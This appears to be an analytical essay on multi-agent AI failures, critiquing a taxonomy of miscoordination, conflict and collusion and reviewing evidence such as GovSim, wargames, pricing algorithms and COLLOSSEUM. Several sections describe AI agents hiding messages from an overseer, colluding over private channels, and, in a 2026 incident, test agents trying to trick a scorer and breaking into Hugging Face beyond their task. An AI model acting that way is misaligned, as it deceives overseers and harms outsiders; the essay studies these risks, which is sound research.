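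Suppose one fleet keeps to the catch limit and the other ignores it. The outcome is (5, 0), the best possible result for the cheating fleet and the worst for the other. It is on the Pareto frontier because the cheating fleet gets less than 5 in every other outcome. Successful exploitation is therefore not conflict by the report's definition. Yet Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, with examples such as threatening to reveal private information or hacking another AI system to restrict its resources.

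One can defend the listing on the grounds that extortion usually wastes something. Suppose a hacker locks up data worth 10 to their owner and demands 4 for their return. If the owner refuses and the hacker destroys the data, both get nothing, which is clearly off the frontier. If the owner pays, the hacker has 4 and the owner has 6, which is on the frontier if the attack cost nothing. If the attack cost the hacker 1, the hacker nets 3 and the owner still has 6. That is just off the frontier, because the owner could have handed over 3 without any attack and kept 7.

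When the victim pays, the definition counts extortion as conflict only because the hacker used up resources on the attack. The victim's loss of 4 makes no difference, and neither would a loss of 9. People object to extortion for other reasons. Counting any waste as conflict also makes the definition very broad, since it then includes an hour of needless haggling over a bicycle.

Adding up the payoffs doesn't solve the problem. It would count the exploited fishery as a failure, since 5 and 0 add up to less than 3 and 3, but extortion that wastes nothing leaves the total unchanged at 10. It also requires measuring both parties' gains on the same scale, which the Pareto frontier does not. Extortion is objectionable because the victim ends up worse off than if the hacker had left them alone, and the definition doesn't include that comparison. This omission matters less for the threats that most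 worried the Center on Long-Term Risk, because carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off than some available deal.

The report's "conflict" category also covers both war and much smaller events. In one of the report's examples, an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. If enough people did this, restaurants would turn diners away and then have empty tables. Hammond and colleagues call this a very low-stakes example.

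Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose the broad term "conflict" for failures to cooperate when interests partly clash, because "cooperation failure" would have applied equally well to miscoordination. However, most people who hear about "AI conflict" will think of fighting. A better reason for keeping the category broad is that the same incentives can lead to overbooking a restaurant and starting an arms race, so research on one may help with the other. But anyone deciding which conflicts to prevent first needs to know how bad they are. Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination by how far a group falls short of its best result, while their definition of conflict depends only on whether the outcome is off the Pareto frontier.

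The report's use of "welfare" can mislead in a similar way. When Hammond and colleagues discuss shared resources, they use the word to mean how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, and they say they don't mean wellbeing. A group could therefore do very well by this measure while causing great suffering to people or animals whose interests none of the agents represented.

The boundary between conflict and miscoordination is also unclear. Suppose both fleets would keep to the limit if each knew the other had agreed to, but the message gets lost. Their interests still partly clash and the outcome is off the frontier, so it is conflict by definition, even though a lost message caused it. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the publication, describes conflict as a failure to cooperate "due to differing goals", which would exclude this case. Hammond and colleagues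 also allow miscoordination between agents whose objectives are largely shared but not identical.

Some later papers draw the main distinction between miscoordination on one hand and conflict and collusion on the other. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, calls miscoordination a "proper failure", in which agents don't reach their objectives, and suggests technical remedies such as shared communication standards. It treats the other two as direct consequences of agents pursuing their own utility. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction between agents "failing incompetently" and agents that "fail competently".

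The fishery supports this division. Each fleet at (1, 1) has made the best choice available to it, so making the fleets cleverer won't help. But the payoffs in the table represent what the agents want, and training can change that. *Institutional AI* therefore goes too far when it argues that, under certain conditions, agents will inevitably drift towards such behaviour regardless of their safety training. If each fleet cared about the other's catch as much as its own, both would keep to the limit.

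### The seven risk factors

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion describe the kind of failure, while the report's *risk factors* describe how failures come about. Hammond and colleagues identify seven, and most of them can lead to more than one kind of failure:

- *Information asymmetries*: some agents know things that others don't. Suppose the seller of the folding bike would accept anything above $30, and the buyer is equally likely to be willing to pay $60 or $100. If the seller can name only one price, asking $60 guarantees a gain of $30, while asking $100 gives a 50% chance of gaining $70, or $35 on average. A sensible seller asks for $100, and half the time loses a sale that both sides wanted. A more intelligent seller with the same information would do the same.
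- *Network effects*: what happens in a group depends on how its members are connected. Instructions can become distorted as one agent delegates to another, for instance. If each handover preserves a given detail 95% of the time, the detail has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten handovers, although every agent looks reliable by itself.
- *Selection pressures*: training, developers and users keep some kinds of agent and discard others. If developers keep whichever agent beats its opponent by the most, then (3, 3) and (1, 1) are equally good for Row, because the margin is zero in both, and (5, 0) is better than either. Cooperative agents will tend to disappear.
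- *Destabilising dynamics*: agents keep adapting to each other's adaptations. With Q-learning, a standard way for an agent to learn by trial and error, a single agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy under modest conditions. When several agents with mixed motives use it, they may go round in circles and never settle.
- *Commitment and trust*: agents that can't make believable promises miss out on good deals, but the means of making promises believable can also serve extortion. Ransomware victims are more likely to pay if the hacker can prove that payment will get their data back.
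- *Emergent agency*: a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has. One termite can't build a mound, but a colony can. Similarly, an AI system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals might together be able to design dangerous compounds.
- *Multi-agent security*: large numbers of agents make new kinds of attack possible. Several agents with limited access might each collect a harmless piece of information, then combine the pieces into something secret. Restricting each agent separately wouldn't prevent this.

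Two of these factors, private information and commitment, appeared earlier in Clifton's agenda. Hammond and colleagues thought game theory alone was too narrow, so they added others from research on complex systems and computer security.

The factors can also combine. Private information might start a conflict, feedback between the agents might escalate it, and a lack of trust might then prevent a truce. Hammond and colleagues say that their list is neither exhaustive nor free of overlaps. In the early talk, Hammond listed problems with training data as an eighth factor. The published report instead discusses biases learned from human data as part of the "selection pressures" factor. Moving this topic was reasonable, but it shows that the number of factors depends partly on editorial judgment.

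The seven risk factors are meant to explain how miscoordination, conflict and collusion arise, but Hammond and colleagues also use them for failures that come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, where the agents' objectives hardly matter. For example, a malicious instruction might spread from agent to agent and make each one leak its owner's passwords. The agents aren't competently pursuing their objectives, and it matters little whether those objectives clash. The report covers such an attack under network effects and security, but the attack needn't fit any of the three failure modes. The failure modes are therefore less comprehensive than they seem when people cite them without the risk factors.

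### What the report leaves out

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so they don't study alignment itself. They concentrate on advanced AI because they think the effects will be most severe when agents are powerful and autonomous. They try to base each risk on real events, earlier research or new experiments. They take a mainly technical view, partly because of their own expertise, and look for fairly narrow research proposals that others could take up.

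The rules about advanced AI and real examples are hard to satisfy together, because groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its announcement that most of these dynamics had "not yet emerged". Many of the examples therefore involve simpler programs, small experiments or people.

Hammond and colleagues say that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as spreading control of AI more widely or making systems more robust. They mention in passing that AI could help settle disputes, for instance by mediating or monitoring agreements, but they don't weigh such benefits against the risks. They also don't estimate how likely or severe the risks are, which they say requires new methods. Their taxonomy is useful for working out what might go wrong with a group of agents, but it isn't enough to decide whether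 to deploy the group.

### Other ways to sort the failures

Security researchers generally begin with what an attacker could do. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They deliberately include threats that these systems make possible but that have not yet been widely observed, so they rely less on real examples than Hammond and colleagues do.

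Christian Schroeder de Witt is also a co-author of the 2025 report, which treats security as one of seven risk factors. His own taxonomy reverses the relationship between security and conflict. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), it lists "conflict and social dilemmas" as one type of threat, alongside others such as disinformation, secret collusion and cascading attacks.

Other security taxonomies are more detailed. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists 193 threats in nine categories, covering only those that differ in kind from the threats to a single, simpler system. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) sorts threats along four dimensions: the affected part of the system, such as its memory or tools; the boundary involved, such as the one between two agents; the security property at stake; and how the agents are organised. This sorting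 helps a defender see where to put protection, but it is less suited to the overfished lake, which involves no security breach.

Engineers have instead built taxonomies from records of agents at work. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Its authors derived the categories from 150 records of teams of language models doing tasks such as coding and mathematics, and they released a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated records. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways of failing and sorted them into three groups:

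- *System design issues*, such as agents that ignore their assigned roles or teams that have no rule for when to stop.
- *Inter-agent misalignment*, such as agents that restart the conversation or ignore what the others have told them. "Misalignment" here means a breakdown in teamwork and has nothing to do with serving a principal's values.
- *Task verification*, where agents check the result badly or not at all.

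*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains that MAST also records whether each failure typically appears before, during or after the team carries out its task.

The members of such a team are supposed to share a goal, so most of these failures would be miscoordination by Hammond and colleagues' definitions, if they count as failures of cooperation at all. MAST thus describes in detail the category that Hammond and colleagues expect to matter less as AI improves. For repairing a team of agents today, this detail is more useful than the broad label "miscoordination", because a specific diagnosis such as "the agents have no rule for when to stop" suggests a repair.

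A taxonomy built from records depends on which records it uses. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures into 65 types, drawing on GitHub software projects and published research. About 63% of the GitHub cases and 67% of the published ones belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents. Hammond and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from incentives. This lets them describe a kind of failure before anyone has seen it, but the resulting categories are very broad.

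Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, come closest to combining the two approaches. They studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different principals and kept information from each other. Some of the agents shared a goal, some had mixed motives and others were competitors, much as in Hammond and colleagues' second question. But Shekkizhar and colleagues use these differences to sort the situations, and sort the failures by which part of the interaction broke down. Their 20 failure modes fall into four categories:

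- *Discovery and delegation*: an agent doesn't find out what another agent can do, or doesn't give it the right work. It might drop a price ceiling when it passes on an instruction, for instance.
- *Grounding and consistency*: an agent has a wrong or outdated idea of what the other side holds, or their records disagree. It might report that a document is missing when another agent, which it never contacted, has it.
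- *Verification*: an agent relies on a claim without checking it, or finds a contradiction and does nothing about it.
- *Conduct and fidelity*: an agent breaks the limits its principal has set or the rules of the auction, market or other mechanism it is taking part in.

The same failure can therefore occur in a friendly team and in a hostile negotiation, though its causes and consequences may differ. For example, a false claim from a colleague is usually a mistake, but an opponent may make one as a tactic.

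Shekkizhar and colleagues also judge each agent by how well it serves its own principal, which helps with the case that Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict misses. Suppose the honest fleet at (5, 0) kept to the limit because its agent believed a false promise. The combined payoff of 5 is close to the maximum of 6, but if we judge the agents separately, we can see that the honest fleet's agent failed to verify a claim and the cheating fleet's agent may have broken the rules.

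The approach works less well for the fleets at (1, 1). Shekkizhar and colleagues test some contract negotiations for Pareto efficiency, so they can detect wasted value, but their failure modes mostly describe something an agent did wrong. In the overfished lake, both agents may well have checked every claim, obeyed every instruction and made the best choice for their own principals.

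## What evidence is there that AI agents fail in these ways?

Hammond and colleagues support their taxonomy with 13 case studies. One shows miscoordination, five show conflict and two show collusion. The remaining five, including the 2010 flash crash, illustrate risk factors rather than any of the three failure modes. Most of the 13 are experiments on language models that are now several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems.

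The case studies also provide different kinds of evidence. Researchers who build a failure on purpose show that it is possible. Finding out whether it happens when nobody arranges it requires records from markets, companies or accidents, which are much easier to find for some categories than for others.

### Miscoordination

To test for miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, by training them further on examples. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described each road scene in words, and the two copies then chose what to do. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, typically by not clearing a path. Copies without this extra training failed in 2 of 40.

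The difference is far too large to be chance, but the researchers had trained the disagreement into the models, so more failures were to be expected. The experiment shows that two agents can each follow a good rule and still block an ambulance if they can't compare rules beforehand. It doesn't help much in estimating how often this would happen on real roads, where all the cars normally follow the same country's law. Unwritten conventions are probably more troublesome. For instance, one company's purchasing agent might treat an unanswered offer as accepted, while another company's sales agent treats it as refused.

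The collections of failures described in the previous section are better evidence that miscoordination happens by itself. Nobody trained the agents in the MAST records to ignore each other, and some of the cases in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* came from software projects outside the laboratory. But somebody had to notice each failure and write it down, so the cases show that such failures happen, but not how often.

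None of this tests the prediction that miscoordination will fade as models improve. The driving experiment used only one generation of model, and the agents could not talk to each other. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from an incident in 2026, when hundreds of agents with a common aim coordinated much better than their developer wanted.

### Conflict

The main experiment on conflict is a more elaborate version of the overfished lake. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents running on the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches are then made public, and the agents can discuss them. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses.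 A run succeeds if the fish last 12 months.

The best plan is easy to work out. If the five agents each catch 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100 every time, and each agent gets 120 tons over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each.

Even an agent that cares only about itself has no reason to empty the lake while the others hold back. If the other four take 10 tons each, it can take at most 60 tons in the first month, half of what it would get by holding back too. But it might still gain by taking slightly too much, and if it knew which month was the last, it would want to take everything then. The agents' interests therefore partly conflict, but less than in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

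Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two mathematically equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a river polluted by factories. Each model had five runs at each problem, so 15 in all. These are the results for the five models that succeeded at least once in the main comparison, and for one that didn't:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average gain per agent (maximum 120) |
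|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The 54% survival rate that Hammond and colleagues quote comes from the 8 successes of GPT-4o, the best model. They describe it as collapse in nearly half of all cases, but that is true only of GPT-4o. Collapse was the normal result for most of the other models.

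Hammond and colleagues also describe a cascade in which one agent takes too much and the others respond by taking more. This can't explain why the weakest models failed, because Haiku and three others used up the whole resource in the first month of every run, before any agent had seen another's catch or talked to it. Piatti and colleagues think that most models failed to work out the long-term effects of their actions. The four weakest may instead have predicted that the others would take too much, in which case taking as much as possible was sensible. Models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents made the resource last longer, with a correlation of 0.83. The models did best with the lake, perhaps because it involves tracking only one quantity, while the pasture and the river involve two.

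Piatti and colleagues then asked the agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, a form of moral reasoning called *universalisation*. The resource lasted significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of the instruction, which includes a warning that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, there will be less next month. That amount is the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to do the hardest part of the calculation. This certainly made the problem easier, though the instruction may also have made the agents more considerate.

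These collapses count as conflict under the 2025 report's definition, but many of them look like failures of foresight, which should become rarer as models improve. In GovSim, the stronger models generally did better. The collapses therefore lend little support to the report's warning that greater capability may make conflict worse.

One variation came closer to a real clash of interests. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into sharing the resource for three months, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain from 66 to 35. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others talked to it. Overall, talking reduced overuse of the resource by 21%.

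All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from their GovSim scores how a current model would manage a lake. Researchers still use the simulation, but often for purposes other than ranking models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a GovSim commons to study self-government, and cites other 2026 work on elected leaders and reputation as ways to sustain cooperation. This seems more useful than another ranking, because real fisheries depend heavily on their rules, and five identical agents with no rules and no owners represent them poorly.

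The other prominent experiment on conflict is a wargame. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had AI agents run eight simulated nations and tested five off-the-shelf language models as the agents. According to Hammond and colleagues, all five models escalated in some form even though peaceful options were available, and arms races developed quickly even from neutral starting conditions. They also cite research in which language models behaved more aggressively than humans in military simulations, or made inconsistent decisions in a crisis.

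These findings are a good reason not to assume that a model will be restrained by default, especially since companies such as Palantir have already built military planning tools on language models. But a wargame measures what a model writes when asked to play a government. Nothing is at stake, and the model may partly be imitating the histories and thrillers in its training data, where crises often lead to war. A model advising a general who can overrule it also has a different job from one playing a head of state.

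Later work such as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) examines how to control the tendency to escalate. However, Hammond and colleagues note that a sufficiently robust AI system could avoid some of the errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse, because it can take in more information and give calibrated estimates of its own uncertainty. Finding out whether AI advisers make war more likely overall would require comparing them with human advisers in the same situations.

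There is little evidence of conflict from outside simulations. In another of the 2025 report's case studies, a trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark for profit, but that market was simulated too. The Amazon pricing bots are arguably a real example, since the two sellers were rivals and both set their prices too high to make a sale. Anthropic's employees traded real belongings through their agents, but the number of completed deals doesn't show how many good bargains the agents missed. Conflict between capable AI agents, which most worried the Center on Long-Term Risk, is therefore the category that relies most on evidence from simulations.

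### Collusion

Collusion has the best evidence from real markets. In 2017 German petrol stations began to adopt software that sets prices automatically, using data such as past prices, information about competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, who found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 9% in markets with competition, and by 28% in markets with two competitors. A 28% rise would take a margin of 10 cents a litre to 12.8 cents.

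This could happen without any agreement. Suppose two stations face each other across a road. A station normally cuts its price to win customers from the other, but if the other's software matches every cut within minutes, the cut wins no customers and only lowers the margin. Both stations then have reason to keep their prices high. This is easier for two stations than for ten, which fits the larger effect in markets with two competitors.

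The software might also have raised margins in other ways, such as by predicting demand better, but that would also benefit stations with no rival nearby to collude with. The link between higher margins and nearby competitors therefore points towards collusion. Hammond and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly suggest" it, which seems fair, though price data can't show what a particular algorithm had learned.

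They also cite evidence of algorithmic collusion on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands, where sellers compete to have the most prominent offer on a product's page. In experiments, pricing algorithms that learn independently can also come to collude in simple simulated markets. The market data show that automated collusion is a real problem, but these programs are far simpler than today's language models, so it is unclear whether more general agents would do the same.

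The 2025 report's evidence on language models concerns steganography. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to send another a hidden message without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and the open model Mixtral 16%, while the older GPT-2 never succeeded. Success was much more common when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The researchers told the models to hide the messages, so the results are evidence only that some models can do this when instructed.

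In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when nobody tells them to collude. They gave teams of agents a shared goal in three settings: assigning software tasks, moving patients and supplies between hospitals, and scheduling meetings. In the main experiment, they gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel. The instructions were otherwise the same as for a control team without the channel, and did not hint that the pair should use it against the others.

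Nakamura and colleagues measured the result in two ways. They had GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, score the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. They also calculated each agent's regret, which is how far its reward fell short of the best it could have got given what the others did. The pair had an advantage if it had less regret than the rest of the team.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the average collusion score by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but zero is well within its interval of −0.52 to 1.19. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 11 or more models would show an increase about a third of the time.

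Nakamura and colleagues write in their abstract that most models show a propensity to collude. Their statistical tests support only the weaker claim that a private channel made agents talk more suspiciously without detectably changing what they did. Even the messages may be fairly innocent. In their example of an unprompted message, one agent claims a task that suits it, suggests that its partner take a different one, and says they should avoid duplicating work. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to plan, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation.

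The researchers ran 50 repetitions with one model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found a statistically significant gain for the pair. But they had picked that model because it already showed a large effect, so they rightly call the result exploratory. Smaller models also seemed to collude more in their actions than larger ones, the opposite of what one would expect if collusion came mainly from greater capability.

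The results were clearer when the researchers did ask for collusion. Telling the pair to maximise its own joint reward increased its advantage in 15 of the 19 models. In the hospital setting, groups achieved their aims more reliably if they included the agent in charge of shared supplies. Checking the agents' claims and monitoring the private channel both reduced collusion significantly. The audit is therefore more useful for deciding which agents and messages to watch than for estimating how often agents will collude.

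These were single-step tasks with achievable goals, usually performed by copies of one model. Agents given an impossible task and days to work on it may behave differently.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of its agents at once to test their hacking skills. It meant each agent to work alone on its own task. By mistake, many of the tasks had no legitimate solution, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for each other. Within days, agents from the test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

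Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. They came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Axios reported thousands of agents on the board in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), but it may have confused the number that used the board with the much larger number in the test.

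The agents mostly wanted Hugging Face's data so that they could learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and trick it into passing them. They had found a way to generate the answers within hours, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

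This doesn't look much like miscoordination. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. The agents developed rules for claiming work and for vetoing each other's actions to avoid interfering with shared tools. They duplicated some work and sometimes came into conflict, but Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The incident gives some support to the view that capable agents with a common aim will find ways to coordinate. Their most serious mistake was a belief they all shared, and better coordination may only have helped spread it.

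Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective". This seems very different from the behavior of the agents that emptied the lake in GovSim, though the agents taking the risk didn't always have much to lose. Many believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen a forged answer, and others had almost used up their budgets. Agents acting as recruiters used these arguments to persuade them.

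Of the three categories, collusion fits best, because the agents cooperated when nobody wanted them to and harmed an outsider by doing so. Hammond and colleagues call colluding agents like these, whose interests are complementary, "jointly misaligned". The agents in the test had no rivalry to overcome, because one agent's success did not prevent another's, whereas petrol stations that collude must resist the incentive to undercut each other.

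One could also call the attack conflict if Hugging Face counts as a party, but only in the very broad sense that includes any waste. The agents never found the general trick they were looking for, and the company suffered a break-in. Both would have been better off if the agents had known how the scorer worked, so the outcome was off the Pareto frontier. Calling this conflict doesn't help us understand the attack.

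Calling the incident collusion also leaves out how it began. Agents were trying to cheat before they found each other, and a single agent that cheats is an alignment problem. Contact between them then made the problem much larger. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some time before the attack, over 90% soon joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned task. The risk factors of emergent agency and multi-agent security describe this growth better than any of the three failure modes.

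According to the 2025 report, agents with a common goal would most often be deployed together by a single principal, and the report discussed them mainly as a source of miscoordination. OpenAI deployed all of these agents but didn't get what it wanted, because the goal they shared wasn't OpenAI's. One researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate in some situations might explain why they followed each other's requests so readily, but the investigation didn't cover training.

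The evidence is unusually detailed for an incident of this kind. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and estimate that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But OpenAI set the period they could study and could redact non-public information from their report. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The account of the agents' motives depends more on its judgement than the broad facts do. For example, Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, a finding that a sympathetic analyst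 could get wrong.

An incident report also has no control group. This one shows that a large group of agents can organise itself against an outsider and do real damage, but not how often this would happen in a test with solvable tasks. It also doesn't show how agents with competing principals would treat each other, because none of the agents in the attack was acting for anyone who stood to lose if the others succeeded. About 95% of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model, which may be why they understood each other's terse messages so easily.

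## Why would aligned AI systems still harm each other or the public?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all had the same principal. Hammond and colleagues also worry about agents whose principals are in conflict, and they argue that aligning each agent isn't enough to prevent harm. An agent that is aligned in the narrow sense takes its own principal's side in any dispute.

Aligned AI systems can produce bad outcomes even when their principals aren't selfish. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units. The first fund values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and the second values street cleaning in Town 2 just as highly. If both give to global warming, each counts 40,000 units of benefit, because it values the other's donation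 as well as its own. But whatever the other fund does, each gains 10,000 units by moving its money to its own town. So both pay for street cleaning, and each ends up with 30,000 units. AI agents that managed the money exactly as their funds wished would do the same.

Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, for AI that does what is good. Such an agent might give to global warming anyway, but it would sacrifice its own fund's interests, and the fund might prefer a different agent. Another partial solution is to have one agent act for both funds. That agent would have to weigh the principals' preferences instead of cooperating with another agent, and the weighing is easy here because the principals agree on the better outcome. If principals are bitterly opposed, aligned agents can do less to help, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to deploy them. They think such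 cases are fairly rare, and that well-meaning people often get drawn into conflicts.

### The traveller's dilemma

Hammond and colleagues go further and claim that capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives" may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. The clearest support comes from the traveller's dilemma, a game the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. In his story, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner separately what the contents were worth.

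Two agents each claim a whole amount from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both agents receive that amount. If they differ, the agent with the lower claim receives that claim plus 2, and the other agent receives the lower claim minus 2. Their payoffs therefore never differ by more than 4, and both agents would much prefer payoffs near 100 to payoffs near 2.

Suppose both agents plan to claim 100. If one claims 99 instead, it gets 101 and the other gets 97. But if the other expects a claim of 99, it should claim 98 and get 100. The same reasoning pushes both claims down to 2, where it stops because an agent that alone raises its claim gets 0. No other pair of claims is stable. If the claims are equal and above 2, either agent gains 1 by claiming one less. If they differ, the higher claimant does better by matching the lower claim.

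In the only equilibrium, each agent therefore gets 2, when each could have had 100. If the maximum claim is 1,000, each loses 998, and the loss grows without limit as the maximum rises. The gap between the agents' payoffs still never exceeds 4.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that each supply part of a service, which is only as good as its worse part. Humanity wants high quality, and so do the agents, except that each slightly prefers to be the one that supplies the lower quality. The only equilibrium is the lowest possible quality. Both agents could be almost perfectly aligned with humanity as a whole, or each could be perfectly aligned with a different group of people whose interests differ slightly.

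How similar these objectives are depends on how one measures them. A difference of 4 is small compared with 100, but the bonus is large compared with a single step. An agent that goes from 100 to 99 gains 1 while the other loses 3, so at each step the agents face nearly a prisoner's dilemma. If they could claim only multiples of 10, an agent that went from 100 to 90 would get only 92, so neither would do it. If they had the same objective, neither would have a reason to undercut. The game shows that a small clash of interests can do enormous damage when agents can exploit it in small steps, but it doesn't show how often real situations have this structure.

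People don't usually play the equilibrium. Most pick a number closer to 100, according to Scientific American's *Sensible Irrationality*. Economists cited in Science News' *Traveler's Dilemma* have suggested that people may be altruistic or well socialised, or may not have thought the game through. David Wolpert, a NASA researcher, told Science News that people expect others to follow the reasoning down only a couple of steps.

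That expectation is enough to make a high claim sensible. If an agent thinks the other will claim either 2 or 100, claiming 2 earns it 2 or 4, while claiming 99 earns it 0 or 101. Claiming 2 is the better choice only if the agent is at least about 98% sure that the other will claim 2. A slight doubt about the other's logic therefore justifies ignoring the equilibrium. Basu agreed with most people's intuition. Replying to a reader in Scientific American, he expected game theorists to give up the assumption that everybody is rational, knows that everybody else is, and so on.

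Language models may behave like people here, since they learn from human writing. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that they tended to cooperate rather than settle into an equilibrium when the prompts covered several rounds and the game wasn't zero-sum. But most models could also follow an explicit instruction to play the best response, so a principal may be able to get a tougher agent just by asking for one. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which covered rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, warns that minor changes in wording may affect a model's decisions unpredictably. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compares providers and generations of models, suggests that the developer matters too.

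This restraint might not survive further training. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect that typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff will end up at the worst outcome, because trial and error would teach them to undercut. More careful reasoning might have a similar effect. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites *Corrupted by Reasoning*, on reasoning models that become free-riders in games where players contribute to a common pool.

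### What would be enough?

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) examines what good outcomes require when each principal hands its decisions to an agent. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but loses 3 to congestion if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took turns on the motorway, they would average 4 each.

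Sourbut and colleagues measure four things that affect how well the principals do:

- *Individual alignment*: how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- *Individual capability*: how close an agent comes to its best possible response to what the others do.
- *Collective alignment*: how similar the agents' preferences are to each other.
- *Collective capability*: how far the agents improve on the result that selfish play could leave them with.

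Even when individual alignment and individual capability are both perfect, the principals can provably lose almost everything. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperation would give the principals 0.99 on average, but the only equilibrium gives them 0.01. High collective alignment doesn't rule out such losses. In the traveller's dilemma, collective alignment approaches its maximum as the number of possible claims grows, but the share of welfare lost approaches 100%.

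These proofs show that such games exist, which is sufficient to support the claim that "alignment is not enough", but they don't show how common the games are. The remedy also works partly by definition, because Sourbut and colleagues measure collective capability by how well the agents do together, whether through promises, norms or something else. Unsurprisingly, agents who score well on this measure get good results. The difficult part is working out how to build them. Even perfect scores on individual alignment and both kinds of capability guarantee only an outcome on the Pareto frontier, since the agents may give one principal's interests more weight than another's.

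Hammond and colleagues also cite ARCHES and Manheim's paper for the claim that alignment isn't enough, but both papers rely on scenarios and toy models rather than general proofs.

### Could capable agents bargain their way out?

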